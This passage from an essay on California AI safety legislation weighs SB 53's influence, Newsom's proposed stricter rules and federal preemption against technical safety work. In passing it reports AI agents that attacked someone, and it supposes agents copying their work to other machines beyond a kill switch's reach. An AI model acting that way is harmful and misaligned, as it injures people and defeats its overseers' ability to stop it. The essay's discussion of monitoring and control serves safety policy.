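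None of this is law yet. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that, according to Newsom, four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom plans another order in December so that agencies can prepare. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development. Newsom would prefer a special session, which could bring the laws into force sooner, but a new legislature takes office on 7 December and the decision will probably fall to Becerra.

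The delay matters because, as Moses explains, California bills normally take effect the following January. Taking effect sooner usually requires a two-thirds vote or a special procedure. A bill passed in the ordinary 2027 session would take effect in January 2028, and at its recent pace OpenAI would release about four more flagship models before then. Legislators could also weaken the bill in the meantime, as they did with SB 53 in the summer of 2025.

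### The copies in New York and Illinois

Ziosi and her co-authors count the spread of SB 53's approach to New York and Illinois as part of the law's influence. Illinois adopted California's structure and added a compulsory audit, which supports their view.

New York is better evidence for displacement. Governor Hochul negotiated away the release ban that the legislature had passed, and the resulting text is much closer to California's SB 53. She might have weakened the bill anyway, but SB 53 gave her a respectable model to copy. So although a weak law can help reformers in states that have no law, it can hurt them in states about to pass a stronger one.

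Congress could repeat New York's choice on a larger scale by making the requirements shared by the three state laws the most that any state could impose. California's new bills could then become unenforceable just as they took effect. The 1967 federal air pollution law let California keep its own standards for cars, and whether a federal AI law includes a similar exception may matter more than any provision of SB 53.

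California's experience since July counts against the strongest version of the displacement account, because SB 53 did not stop the governor from proposing much stricter rules within four months of a serious incident. It also makes the prediction that future laws will resemble current ones look too confident. But the stricter rules have only been proposed, and the governor who proposed them is about to leave office.

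### From weak laws to technical work

Extra policy work could still matter even if most future laws turn out weak. Suppose the chance of a binding safety standard in California next year is 10 percent, and ten more skilled people could raise it to 12. That increase would be worth as much as one from 60 to 62 percent. The argument against extra policy work requires evidence that more people would make little difference, and the weakness of past laws is poor evidence of that if few people were trying to strengthen them. Moses cites an estimate by the researcher Nikola Jurkovic that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety in California state legislation. If that is roughly right, an additional person could plausibly make a difference, although this also depends on the number of paid lobbyists on the other side.

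The histories suggest that the timing and kind of work also matter. Copeland's bill stalled for years, then became law within months of a disaster. Someone judging the work on that bill in 1936 would have called it a failure. Advocates can't control when a shock comes, but they can have a good draft ready and try to stop legislators from cutting it back once attention fades.

Choosing technical work requires comparing it with the alternatives, because its results may also go unused. OpenAI adopted its more expensive monitoring only after its agents had attacked someone. A developer that cares less about safety has little reason to pay for such measures unless a law or a customer demands them. Shlegeris's focus on cheap techniques is a sensible response, but some precautions will stay expensive.

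The two kinds of work also depend on each other. Newsom asked in his order about the "technical feasibility" of its proposals, and a legal duty to maintain a kill switch is of little use if nobody can verify that the switch would stop hundreds of agents that have already copied their work to other machines. If a researcher found a way to test this, the value of that technical work would depend heavily on whether California passes the bill.
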